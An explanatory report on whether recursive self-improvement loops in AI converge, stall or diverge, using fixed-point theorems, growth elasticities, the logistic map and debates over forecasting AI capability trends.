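# Do self-improvement loops in AI converge, stall or diverge?

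## What is a self-improvement loop, and what can become of it?

A self-improvement loop is a process whose product helps to make the next, better version of the process. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, can translate an improved version of its own code. Engineers use computers to design the chips for later computers. AI research is now the example that draws the most attention. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, which speeds up work on later models. What happens to such a loop after many rounds is partly a mathematical question that predates the technology.

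### Good's argument and its missing step

The classic argument comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He had been just as sure six years earlier, when he wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a good enough machine went to work on designing a better one.

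The argument depends on repetition, as Ord (2026) makes explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with the first machine creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. But each machine can be better than the last by any amount, however small. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent more capable again, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine designs one better than itself, as Good supposed, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above that of the first machine. An explosion needs the further premise that each gain makes the next gain large enough.

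Later writers tried to fill this gap. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers added a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking what return a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. Economists have since restated the premise in terms that could be measured. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some input that the machines cannot supply limits the loop.

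### Two ways to write a loop

Writing the loop as a formula makes "large enough" precise. Let x be the state of the system, usually a single number such as the speed of a program or a capability score. Let F be the improvement step, which covers everything that happens in one round to turn a system into its improved successor. The loop applies F repeatedly, so a starting level x₀ leads to x₁ = F(x₀), then x₂ = F(x₁), and so on. Ord writes the same rule as the old level plus a gain, which in this notation is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ). This form is useful because the dispute is about how the gain f depends on the level.

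The other way is to drop the rounds and treat improvement as continuous, using the equation dx/dt = f(x). Here dx/dt is the speed at which x rises, which depends only on the current level of x. This is the standard way to model feedback in physics, engineering and economics, and it works well when rounds are very short. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps that last about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes that well enough. A round of AI development may last months or years, so the steps matter more.

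Converting rounds to dates also requires the generation time, Ord's name for the calendar time that one round takes. Suppose each version of a system is twice as good as the last, but the first round takes one year, the next two, the next four and the next eight. The system then reaches levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, which is a straight line when plotted against time. We therefore can't infer the pace of progress from the doubling alone, without knowing how long the rounds take. The choice between a smooth equation and separate rounds also matters at the extreme, because a smooth equation can reach infinity at a finite date and a loop with rounds of fixed length cannot.

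### Converging, stalling, diverging

A loop *converges* when it approaches a finite level that another round would not change. For example, if each round halves the level and adds 5, a loop that starts at 2 goes to 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and 9.75. Each round closes half of the remaining distance to 10, and a loop at 10 stays there. Mathematicians call such a level a fixed point and have theorems on when repeated steps must lead to one.

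A loop *stalls* when its level keeps rising without limit but each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose each round adds 1 divided by the current level, a crude model of a system that gets harder to improve as it gets better. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and 3.55. It passes 10 after about 50 rounds, 100 after about 5,000 and 1,000 after about 500,000, and it will eventually pass any number.

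A loop *diverges* when it grows without limit, at an exponential rate or faster. Doubling is the simplest case: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Adding the square of the present level at each step gives faster growth: 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806 and then more than three million.

(Loops can also get worse, or run in circles, if the step sometimes does harm. Replacing x by 10/x sends 2 to 5 and 5 back to 2 for ever.)

It can be hard to tell a converging loop from a stalling one by watching it, because gains can shrink whether or not there is a ceiling. If a loop starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, its levels are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it never reaches 2. If it instead gains a half, then a third, then a quarter, its levels look similar at 1.5, 1.83 and 2.08. But as Ord points out, steps that shrink in this second way add up to more than any finite amount, although the loop needs more than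 12,000 rounds to reach 10.

This is why "there is no upper limit" and "progress will accelerate" are separate claims. In continuous form, the stalling example is dx/dt = 1/x, and its level grows like the square root of time. If time is measured in years, a process that starts at 1 reaches 10 after about 50 years and 100 after about 5,000. Showing that machine intelligence has no ceiling anywhere near the human level would be important, but it would not establish that machine intelligence will take off.

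### Elasticity, and the shapes of growth

"Large enough" can be measured with an elasticity, a term from economics for the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory's output grows with the square root of its staff, increasing the staff by one per cent, from 100 researchers to 101, raises output by about half a per cent, so the elasticity is 0.5. To double its output, the laboratory would need to go from 100 researchers to 400.

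In a self-improvement loop, the input is the level x and the output is the speed of improvement, dx/dt. The elasticity is the percentage by which the speed rises when the level rises by one per cent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the elasticity is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises, which they call "fizzling out". If it is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, read as a claim about speed, implies an elasticity of exactly 1, the boundary between fizzling out and acceleration.

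Many models use the equation dx/dt = k·xᵖ, where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. The elasticity is then p at every level. The table lists some common cases, along with S-shaped growth, which does not follow this equation.

| Shape of growth | Speed at level x | Elasticity of speed to level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of time | k/x | −1 | stalls |
| Linear | k | 0 | stalls |
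| Quadratic | k·√x | 0.5 | stalls |
| Exponential | k·x | 1 | diverges, with a constant doubling time |
| Faster than exponential | k·x² | 2 | diverges, with a shrinking doubling time |
| S-shaped (logistic) | k·x·(1 − x/K) | starts near 1, then falls without limit | converges to K |

In the quadratic growth row, the levels run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, so the gains get bigger (3, 5, 7, 9), which in everyday speech is acceleration. But each doubling takes longer than the one before. When economists write about accelerating AI progress, they usually mean a rising percentage growth rate, a much stronger condition that quadratic growth doesn't meet.

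The term "fizzling out" can also mislead, because the level never stops rising if the elasticity is any constant below 1, even a negative constant. A smooth loop converges only if its speed falls to zero at some finite level, as it does at the ceiling K of the S-shaped curve.

That curve is also the one an observer is most likely to misread. If the ceiling is 1,000, the percentage growth rate at level 10 is 99 per cent of what it would be with no ceiling, and at level 100 it is still 90 per cent. The system has improved tenfold while its growth rate has fallen by only about a tenth, a change that noisy measurements could easily hide. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). The same applies to faster-than-exponential growth, which Ord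 expects to describe at most part of any real process before some limit takes over.

### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Instead of these terms, most of the public debate uses "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s and that now has at least three meanings. METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier AI systems, set out who uses which meaning in a July 2026 note. In all of them, a model's capabilities feed back into improving models. For some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback is enough. Lambert reserves the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's essay, reserve it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

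The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already here. Ord, who uses the phrase "very inclusively", counts cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic writes in its essay that "We are not there yet". Lambert sets three conditions: the loop must be closed, each improved model must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent these conditions from holding, and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A linear path is a stall, even though Lambert accepts that the models are improving themselves.

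Journalists have switched between these meanings within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI speeding up AI research, "a process known as recursive self-improvement". In June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) used the term for AI that builds its successors on its own, and described this as the likely next step. Because the meaning changed, recursive self-improvement could be under way in May and still to come in June even if little had changed in the laboratories.

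After surveying 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that the field's vocabulary "conflates fundamentally different ambitions", from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counts repeated optimisation as recursive self-improvement only if the gains strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. Some systems have met that test in limited settings, but Wen finds that existing studies do not yet establish that self-improvement can reliably accelerate.

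Cunningham and colleagues drop the phrase as a technical term and define four separate concepts. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost, even if people still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can speed up progress, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far more exact claim than Good's.

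None of the first three guarantees the next. Computers have helped to design computers for decades, with people in charge. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and work ten times as fast, yet each doubling could still take longer than the last because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In the equation above, that laboratory would have raised k but left p below 1. Acceleration does not require full automation either. In one of the futures in Anthropic's essay, efficiency gains compound while people still set the research directions and judge the results. Clark has elsewhere called this the "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, as opposed to the "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor.

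So a forecast about one of these things is weak evidence about another. In May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. That is a forecast of automation, and progress could slow down after it comes true, or speed up even if it fails because people stay in the loop.

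## When does repeated improvement settle at a fixed point?

The loop that halves its level and adds 5 each round ends up at 10 wherever it starts. Stefan Banach proved a theorem in his 1920 doctoral thesis that explains why. It also covers loops whose states are not single numbers, as long as we can measure the distance between two states.

### Banach's contraction theorem

Take any two states of a system and apply the improvement step F to both. If the results are always closer together than the originals, by at least some fixed factor c below 1, then F is a *contraction*. In symbols, with d(x, y) for the distance between x and y:

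d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for all x and y, where 0 ≤ c < 1.

According to the theorem, a contraction F has exactly one fixed point x*, and applying F repeatedly converges to x* from every starting state, provided two conditions hold. F must map every state in the set to a state in the set, and the set must be *complete*, meaning that every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has its limit in the set. The positive numbers are not complete, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … converges to zero, which is not positive.

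Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* gives the full proof, which is short. There can't be two fixed points, because F would leave both in place, but a contraction must shrink the distance between them. Repeating the loop leads to the fixed point. If the first round moves the system a distance s, the second moves it at most cs, the third at most c²s, and so on. After n rounds, all the remaining moves together cover at most cⁿs + cⁿ⁺¹s + … = cⁿs/(1 − c). This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the states get closer and closer together and, because the space is complete, converge to a limit. Another round would leave that limit in place, because F sends nearby states to nearby states.

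The same sum gives an error bound, which limits how far the loop can still be from its fixed point after n rounds:

d(xₙ, x*) ≤ cⁿ/(1 − c) · d(x₀, x₁).

The step x → 0.5x + 50 has a fixed point at 100, the solution of x = 0.5x + 50. A loop that starts at 20 goes to 60, 80, 90 and 95, and one that starts at 180 goes to 140, 120, 110 and 105. Both halve their distance to 100 every round. For the first loop, c is 0.5 and the first move is 40, so the bound after three rounds is 0.125/0.5 × 40 = 10, which is exactly the distance from 90 to 100. Conrad notes that the bound can't be improved for straight-line steps like this one.

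A second version of the bound uses only the last round's change. The distance left is at most c/(1 − c) times the size of that change. When c is 0.5, the distance left is no larger than the last change. When c is 0.9 it may be nine times as large, and when c is 0.99, 99 times. The size of the last gain therefore doesn't show how close a loop is to its limit unless c is also known. After a one-point gain, the limit is at most one point away if c is 0.5, but it could be as many as 99 points away if c is 0.99.

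The theorem needs a single factor c below 1 that works for every pair of states, which is a stronger condition than every pair getting closer. Conrad's counterexample is x → x + 1/x for levels of 1 and above, the step behind the earlier example of stalling. This step brings any two levels closer together, but levels of 10 and 11 end up 0.991 times as far apart as before, and levels of 100 and 101 end up 0.9999 times as far apart. The factor approaches 1 as the levels rise, so no c below 1 works for all of them, and the step has no fixed point. If the states fill a closed and bounded range, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, it is enough that every pair gets closer.

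### The slope test

Few realistic steps contract everywhere, but we can often check what happens close to a fixed point x*. When the system is near x*, each round multiplies its deviation from x* by about F′(x*), the slope of F at that point. A fixed point therefore attracts nearby states if the slope there lies between −1 and 1, a test May (1976) gives in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*.

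When the slope is positive and below 1, the loop approaches the fixed point steadily, as with the 0.5 above. When the slope is negative, the loop jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other. One of Conrad's examples is pressing the cosine key repeatedly on a calculator set to radians. Starting from 0, the display shows 1, then 0.540, then 0.858, then 0.654, and it closes in from alternate sides on 0.739, where the slope is about −0.67.

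The test can fail in two ways. The step x → 1.2x − 20 also has its fixed point at 100, but with a slope of 1.2. A loop that starts at 101 goes to 101.2 and 101.44 and keeps climbing, while one that starts at 99 goes to 98.8 and 98.56 and keeps falling. The fixed point has become a threshold, and a small difference in the starting level decides between growth and decline. With a slope of −1.2, as in x → 220 − 1.2x, a loop that starts at 101 goes to 98.8, 101.44 and 98.27, in ever wider swings. At a slope of exactly 1 or −1 the test gives no answer. (The slope is −1 at the fixed point of x → 10/x, the earlier example of a loop that runs in circles.)

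Passing the test guarantees only local convergence, meaning that a system will approach the fixed point if it starts close enough. The test doesn't show how close it must start.

### Gains that trigger further gains

The debate about AI usually concerns gains more than levels. Suppose that a first improvement is worth one unit, that it makes possible a second improvement worth g units, and that every later gain is again g times the one before. The total is

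1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is between 0 and 1.

This is the contraction theorem again, applied to the step "multiply the total by g and add 1", whose fixed point is 1/(1 − g).

If g is 0.5, the total gain is twice the first gain. If g is 0.9, it is ten times the first gain. If g is 1, each gain equals the last, so the total grows without limit, but only linearly (1, 2, 3, 4), and this report classes such a loop as stalled. A loop diverges only if g stays above 1 by some fixed margin. At 1.1, every gain is 10 per cent larger than the one before.

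The total is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20. A cascade with a higher g also needs more gains to approach its total. At g = 0.5, four gains deliver more than 90 per cent of the total. At g = 0.9 that takes 22 gains, and at g = 0.99 it takes 230. An observer who saw only the first ten gains of a cascade with g = 0.99 would find them almost equal in size and might reasonably conclude that the cascade had no limit.

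Nuclear engineers use the same formula. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. When k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. With such a source, the neutron level settles at 1/(1 − k) times the source's output. In *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986, so a reactor can amplify its source more than seventyfold and still reach a stable level.

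Writers on AI have borrowed the comparison, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar reproduction number for AI research. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* objects that self-improving AI is more complex than a chain reaction. In the simple reactor model, the fuel and the control rods set k, and adding neutrons doesn't change it, but the gains in a self-improvement loop may themselves change g. They may raise g if better systems are better at finding improvements, or lower it if they have used up the easy ones. An estimate of g from the latest round therefore gives the total only if g stays constant.

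Evidence that AI speeds up AI research shows only that g is above zero. Even with a large speed-up, g can be below 1 and the total finite, just as a reactor can amplify its source seventyfold and still shut down when the source is removed.

### A ceiling is enough, but it may take for ever

A loop can converge even if it is not a contraction. If its level never falls and never passes some fixed ceiling, it must approach a limit. Let L be the lowest such ceiling. The level must at some point come within any given distance of L, because otherwise a lower number would also be a ceiling. It then stays within that distance, because it never falls and cannot pass L.

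This is the most robust result in the section because it requires no distance factor or slope, and the step can change from round to round. But it doesn't determine where the limit is or how quickly the loop approaches it. For example, starting from ½, the step x → 1/(2 − x) produces ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on towards 1. The slope at the fixed point is exactly 1, so the slope test is inconclusive, and progress is very slow. The gap to the limit falls to 1 per cent after 98 rounds and to 0.1 per cent after 998. A loop that halved its gap each round would reach those levels in 6 and 9 rounds.

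Gerhardy's *Functional interpretation and the finite convergence principle* points to a worse case: Specker sequences, which rise towards a limit but have no computable rate of convergence. No program can take a desired accuracy and return a number of rounds that is sure to be enough. It would be odd for a real research programme to behave like that, but the example shows that a ceiling alone doesn't tell us how quickly a process will approach its limit. Physics presumably limits what any computer can do, so machine capability that only ever rises must converge eventually, but this tells us almost nothing about the next ten years.

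### The same S-curve, in smooth time and in rounds

The S-shaped curve in the earlier table comes from the logistic equation, dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K), where k is now the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. The term in brackets falls to zero as x approaches K, so growth stops there. However large k is, a smooth process that starts below K can't overshoot it, because it would have to pass through K, where its rate of change is zero.

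Now suppose that growth comes in rounds lasting h years, and that the level at the start of a round fixes the growth for the whole round. The level then goes from x to x + h·k·x·(1 − x/K). After a change of units, this becomes the logistic map,

x → μx(1 − x), with μ = 1 + hk,

where x now runs from 0 to 1. May, an ecologist, used it as a model of animals that breed once a season. The ceiling K has become the fixed point 1 − 1/μ, and the slope there is 2 − μ. By the slope test the fixed point attracts nearby states when μ is between 1 and 3. The table follows the map from x = 0.2 for three values of μ.

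| Round | μ = 2.8 | μ = 3.2 | μ = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.512 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 0.513 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.513 | 0.566 |
| 6 | 0.663 | 0.799 | 0.958 |
| 7 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.156 |
| Fixed point | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.744 |
| Slope at the fixed point | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

At μ = 2.8 the level overshoots, falls back too far, and settles at 0.643 in shrinking swings. At 3.2 it alternates permanently between 0.513 and 0.799. As μ rises further, the cycle lengthens to four, eight and then sixteen steps, and from about 3.57 May finds chaos. Narrow windows of regular behaviour remain, including one with a three-step cycle that opens at about 3.83. At 3.9 the numbers show no repeating pattern, although the rule contains no randomness. Prediction also fails. A second run that starts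 at 0.201 stays close to the first for about six rounds, but after 11 rounds it is at 0.72 and the first is at 0.34.

The map behaves differently from the smooth equation because it can overshoot. The brake in the equation responds to the level at every instant, but in the map it responds only once a round, and by then a fast-growing level has already passed the point where it should have stopped. Shorter rounds fix this. If k stays the same and each round takes half as long, μ falls from 3.9 to 2.45, and the chaotic loop settles at a fixed point.

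A quantity can overshoot in this way only if it can fall, as the size of a herd can. If a developer tests each new AI model and keeps the old one when the new one is worse, the performance of the model it keeps never falls, so that performance can't cycle or vary chaotically. Quantities without such a safeguard, such as spending, are more likely to oscillate. If companies based their spending on each generation of models on the returns from the last one, spending could swing widely even if the technology improved smoothly.

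### Do the theorems apply to AI?

The contraction theorem and the slope test both assume a fixed step F and a closed set of states. The theorem also assumes a meaningful distance between any two states. Some loops in computing nearly meet these assumptions, though AI research as a whole fits them much less well. A compiler that recompiles its own unchanged source code applies the same step each time. So does a developer who keeps retraining a model on its own output with an unchanged recipe, apart from chance in the sampling.

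The first difficulty is defining the state, which must include everything that affects the next round because F has to give one successor for each state. The full state would include the model, its training data, the available computing power and the people involved. A benchmark score isn't enough, because two models with the same score may differ in how well they do research. If later rounds add new kinds of hardware or data, the set of possible states also changes.

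A proof that an AI loop is a contraction is meaningful only if the distance it uses was chosen because it reflects what the systems can do. Conrad describes a converse of Banach's theorem, under which very unlikely steps can count as contractions if distance may be defined freely. For example, doubling is a contraction under one complete but strange measure of distance, and the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... then converges to zero.

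The deepest difficulty is the assumption that the step F stays fixed. A system that changes how it improves changes F, and it may then fail to converge even if every round is a contraction. Levin, Dyn and Viswanathan (2016), in *Attractors of sequences of function systems and their relation to non-stationary subdivision*, worked out what can still be guaranteed. Their simplest counterexample alternates between two steps, x → x/2 and x → x/2 + c, where c is now just a constant. Each step halves the distance between any two points. With c = 30, repeating the first step alone would lead to 0 and repeating the second would lead to 60, but alternating them leads to a permanent swing between 20 and 40.

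If the fixed point moves, the level may never settle. Suppose each step closes half the distance to a target that starts at 100, and better methods raise the target by 10 every round. Each step is still a contraction with c = 0.5, but the level rises without limit, soon by about 10 a round. If the target doubled every round instead, the level would grow exponentially. Diminishing returns within each method are therefore compatible with stalling or diverging overall, provided that new methods keep arriving. Both sides in the AI debate can describe the same history this way, with one pointing to the flattening of each method and the other to the rising target.

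One repair is to treat the method and the system as a single joint state, so that the same step updates the pair each time even though the method changes. *Generalized Fiber Contraction Mapping Principle* (2024) builds on a theorem of this kind: if the method settles from every starting point, and the system's step contracts for a given method, then the pair also settles under some continuity conditions. But the theorem assumes that the method evolves independently of the system, whereas in self-improving AI the system also influences the method.

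*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) applies fixed-point theorems to the related problem of how an AI system could rewrite itself without losing its goals. It uses Banach's theorem and also Schauder's, which requires only a continuous step on a suitably bounded set of states. Schauder's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that repeating the step will lead to it, so a self-modifying system could fail to reach a stable version of itself even when one exists.

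Several conclusions do survive a changing F:

- A level that never falls and has a ceiling converges, whatever happens to the method.
- If every gain is at most g times the one before, for some fixed g below 1, the total gain is at most 1/(1 − g) times the first. This fails if the ratio can creep up to 1, as it does in the earlier series of gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on.
- If the steps themselves settle down to one contraction, and the states stay within a closed and bounded range, the loop converges to that contraction's fixed point. Levin and colleagues prove this, which makes "do the methods stop changing?" a central question.
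- Two loops that go through the same sequence of steps from different starting points draw together, if the product of the contraction factors shrinks to zero. An early lead would then fade, even if neither loop settles.
- If every step shrinks the distance to some reference point by a factor of at least c and then adds at most M, a loop that starts within M/(1 − c) of that point stays within it. In the alternating example, with zero as the reference point, this confines the loop to within 60 of zero.

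All but the first of these require a limit on how much the method can change or on how large the next gain can be. Such a limit has to come from evidence about research, because nobody can derive it from the mathematics.

### Why early data can't settle it

The early part of an S-curve, as noted earlier, is easy to mistake for an exponential, so we can't skip the theory and read the outcome off a graph. Compare three processes that start at 1 and initially double every year: a pure exponential, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000, and another with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32, 31.9 and 31.0, a difference of at most 3 per cent. After ten years they stand at 1,024, 929 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768, about 7,700 and 970.

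Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better measurement may not help predict where growth will level off. Early data reveal the initial growth rate, but the ceiling depends on the brake on growth, which has hardly begun to act. Three perfect measurements would determine an exactly logistic curve, but there is usually no good reason to assume that the curve is exactly logistic. The brake might not act until the level reaches half its ceiling. The early curve would then be exactly exponential, and no number of perfect measurements of it would reveal the ceiling.

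S-curves fitted before growth has reached its turning point tend to place that point too early. In a simulated epidemic that Sandberg and colleagues ran, the estimated turning point kept landing close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same tendency, with fitted curves flattening "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. Forecasts of peak oil have also been too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and decades of later forecasts of an imminent peak had failed by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021.

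Researchers now have the same dispute about AI. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's charts show it growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. Their fit minimised squared errors in the time horizon rather than its logarithm, so the few newest models with the longest horizons largely determined the result. They also fitted the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying models and one for their trained reasoning, which put the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and they accept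 that data alone can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

Later data count against the June 2025 date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results up to Claude Mythos, the last model on the chart, which METR added in May 2026. They criticise how METR converts test results into time horizons, but they do not challenge the exponential growth, which had continued eleven months past the supposed turning point. This is good evidence against a ceiling just above the mid-2025 level, but almost no evidence about a ceiling a hundred times higher.

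## When does repeated improvement run away?

Every diverging loop grows without limit, but most are still at a finite level on any given date. Exponential growth is an example, however high its rate. Some equations describe faster growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date, which Ord calls *singular growth*. Singular growth is easy to get from a smooth equation but much harder to get from a loop whose rounds take time.

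### The power law and its date of infinity

The equation dx/dt = k·xᵖ has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by xᵖ and adding up the changes from the starting level x₀ gives, for any p other than 1,

x¹⁻ᵖ = x₀¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − p)·k·t.

When p is below 1, the right-hand side rises linearly with time, and x eventually grows like time raised to the power 1/(1 − p), which is the square of time when p = 0.5. When p is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, and the solution is the exponential x = x₀·eᵏᵗ.

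When p is above 1, the exponent 1 − p is negative, so the left-hand side shrinks as x grows. The right-hand side now falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

t* = x₀¹⁻ᵖ / (k(p − 1)).

The left-hand side can only approach zero if x goes to infinity, so t* is the date of infinity.

With p = 2, a starting level of 1 and k = 0.5 per year, t* = 1/(0.5 × 1) = 2 years, and the level at time t is 2/(2 − t). The level reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, 8 after a year and three quarters, and 200 after 1.99 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. The doubling times form the same sum as the shrinking gains in the earlier cascade.

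For other exponents, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. The table still uses x₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 per year. It compares the level halfway to the date when it becomes infinite with the level an exponential (p = 1) would have reached by then.

| p | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Infinity after | Level halfway there | Exponential at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
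| 2 | 50% | 2 years | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 4 years | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 93% | 20 years | 1,024 | 148 |
| 1.01 | 99.3% | 200 years | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced an infinity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, and that an exponent closer to 1 only delays it.

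The date at which the level becomes infinite has little meaning when p is close to 1. At p = 1.01 that takes two centuries, but the level passes 10³⁰ within the first century, and something would surely have stopped any real process before then. A loop with p = 0.99 counts as stalling, yet it would reach 4 × 10¹⁷ in the same century. The three cases (p below, equal to and above 1) eventually behave completely differently, but only very good measurements could tell them apart in the first few decades.

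### A test for any smooth loop

A real loop need not follow a power law. In the general equation dx/dt = f(x), the loop climbs a small distance dx in a time of dx/f(x), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the start to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞.

The loop reaches infinity only if the total is finite, and it does so at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f to stay positive at every level from x₀ upwards, because a loop stops at any level where f is zero, as the logistic curve does at its ceiling, however fast it would have grown above that level.

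For the example with p = 2, the integral of 1/(0.5x²) from 1 to infinity is 2, which agrees with the formula.

A loop can also outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, though no power law produces this kind of growth. One example is f(x) = k·x·log x, starting above 1, where the logarithm is positive. The percentage growth rate is k·log x, which rises without limit, so the loop eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(x·log x) is log(log x), which goes to infinity, though extremely slowly, so by the test the loop stays finite at every date.

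This is easier to see from the logarithm of the level, y = log x. It obeys dy/dt = k·y, so the logarithm grows exponentially and the level is the exponential of an exponential. If the logarithm doubles every year, the level squares every year. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. It passes 10¹⁰⁰ in a little over eight years and reaches a million digits in less than 22, but it is finite on every date.

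Slightly stronger feedback, f(x) = x·(log x)², makes x reach infinity in finite time, because y = log x then obeys dy/dt = y², the power law with p = 2. Moravec found a series of such borderline cases. Multiplying x·log x by log(log x) gives a triple exponential, which stays finite at all finite times, and a further nested logarithm gives a quadruple one. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes x reach infinity in finite time again.

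Ord thinks a real loop could fall into this narrow band if the x and the log x have separate causes. Suppose x is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log x because researchers learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to x·log x. He concedes that any tendency for researchers to duplicate work, or for ideas to get harder to find, could easily push the loop out of the band.

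In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but output stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. In their model, Type I follows if machines take over all the production of goods while technology improves at a steady percentage rate. Type II follows if machines also take over the production of ideas and if each idea makes later ones easier to find.

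### Rounds of fixed length never get there

The smooth equation dx/dt = x², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. Its counterpart in rounds is the earlier example x → x + x², which goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then about 10.7 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, which is double-exponential growth, but every level is finite.

No step rule can make the level infinite in a finite number of rounds, because the starting level is finite and each round adds a finite gain. Ord points out that even a loop that adds eˣ to its level x grows only as a tower of exponentials, which gets one exponential taller each round. If rounds have a fixed length, the loop completes only finitely many of them before any date, so its level can't become infinite in finite time.

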